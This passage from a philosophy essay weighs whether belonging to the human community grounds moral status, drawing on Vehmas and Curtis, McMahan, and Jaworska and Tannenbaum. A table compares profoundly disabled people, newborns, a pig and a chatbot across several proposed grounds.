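The relationship they mean is belonging to the human community. Someone belongs if human beings bore her, brought her up, cared for her and treated her as human. She doesn't need to vote, work or talk, but she must be conscious enough for others to care for her or be cruel to her. Their account therefore leaves out babies with anencephaly. It also leaves out pets, because people love a dog as a dog, feeding it from a dish on the floor and throwing sticks for it. The six human beings in the table belong to the community if others have taken them in, but a pig and a chatbot do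 not belong to it.

McMahan raises a serious problem for any view on which people get their status from how their community treats them. Until fairly recently, many countries hid people with profound disabilities in dismal institutions and largely ignored them. On such a view, those people had a lower status than disabled people have today, and neglecting them was less wrong because the neglect was so thorough. That conclusion is plainly unacceptable, and it applies directly to the woman nobody visits.

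Vehmas and Curtis say that society has a responsibility to all children, particularly when their parents are not there to care for them. This is right, but if the community ought to take in an abandoned child, she has a claim on it before it does so, and her status can't come from being taken in. They could instead argue that her status comes from being fed and washed, since she would have died if nobody had done this. A little grudging care would then be enough to protect her from being killed, which seems odd, and a baby left in a forest at birth has not had even that.

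In 2014, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum proposed an account that handles neglect better. When a father plays a game with his baby and she smiles back, he is helping her towards a life of reasoning. They think her part in the game is already an incomplete form of following a rule, just as a beginner's slow notes are an incomplete form of playing the piano. A disabled child can do this too, even if she will never reason fully, because a carer can still reasonably guide her by the ideal of a flourishing human life. A dog can flourish without reasoning, so nobody has to raise it by that standard.

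On this view, the capacity belongs to the child, even though she needs someone else to exercise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with the ability to play a squash match, which a player keeps even when she has no opponent. The baby in the forest and the woman in the institution could both play the smiling game if anyone came. The account is less helpful for someone who can no longer respond to anybody. It also shows only that people with this capacity have a higher status than a dog, and that status may still fall short of full moral status.

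### Several grounds at once

Each ground, taken alone, leaves someone out or includes more than most people want, so one could accept several, as Vehmas and Curtis do. They agree with McMahan that the mental capacities of a person are enough for full moral status, but hold that belonging to the human community is enough too. One could add sentience as a ground for a lesser status, which would give the pig some protection.

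The table shows which of the main grounds each case meets, assuming that somebody has cared for the human beings in it.

| Case | Sentient? | Subject of a life? | Of a rational kind? | In the human community? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | Probably not yet | Yes | Yes |
| Lucid retired 85-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lucid person with terminal cancer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with advanced dementia | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
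| Conscious person with profound congenital cognitive disability | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Aware but unresponsive patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pig | Yes | Yes, when mature | No | No |
| Chatbot | No good evidence | No good evidence | Disputed | No |

On Vehmas and Curtis's account, all six human beings can have full moral status. The two lucid women and the unresponsive patient have it because of both their minds and their place in the community. The newborn and the people with dementia and profound disability have it only because of their place in the community. A chatbot would qualify only if it had the mind of a person.

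Critics complain that such a view has no unity, since it gives the same status for two unrelated reasons. This is not a serious fault by itself. A woman can owe a man ten pounds because she borrowed it or because she promised it to him, and the debt is the same. But we understand how each of those reasons creates the debt. It is less clear why being cared for as a human being should give someone exactly as much protection as being able to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related question of why someone who qualifies on both grounds doesn't have a higher status than someone who qualifies on one.

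Vehmas and Curtis admit that they chose the second ground because it gives the answer they wanted, and defend this as a normal way of doing moral philosophy. They began with the belief that a profoundly disabled person matters more than any animal, found that a theory based only on mental capacities contradicted it, and changed the theory. They point out that McMahan did something similar. He considered two men: Bright, who is capable of subtle relationships and intense aesthetic experience, and Dull, who is not. He could not believe that killing Dull was less wrong than killing Bright, so he added the threshold to his theory.

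This is a fair reply to McMahan, but, like the Moorean reply, it supports the disabled woman's protection better than her superiority to every animal. Only the belief in her superiority requires us to keep animals out of the community, since we could let the pig in without taking any protection away from the woman.
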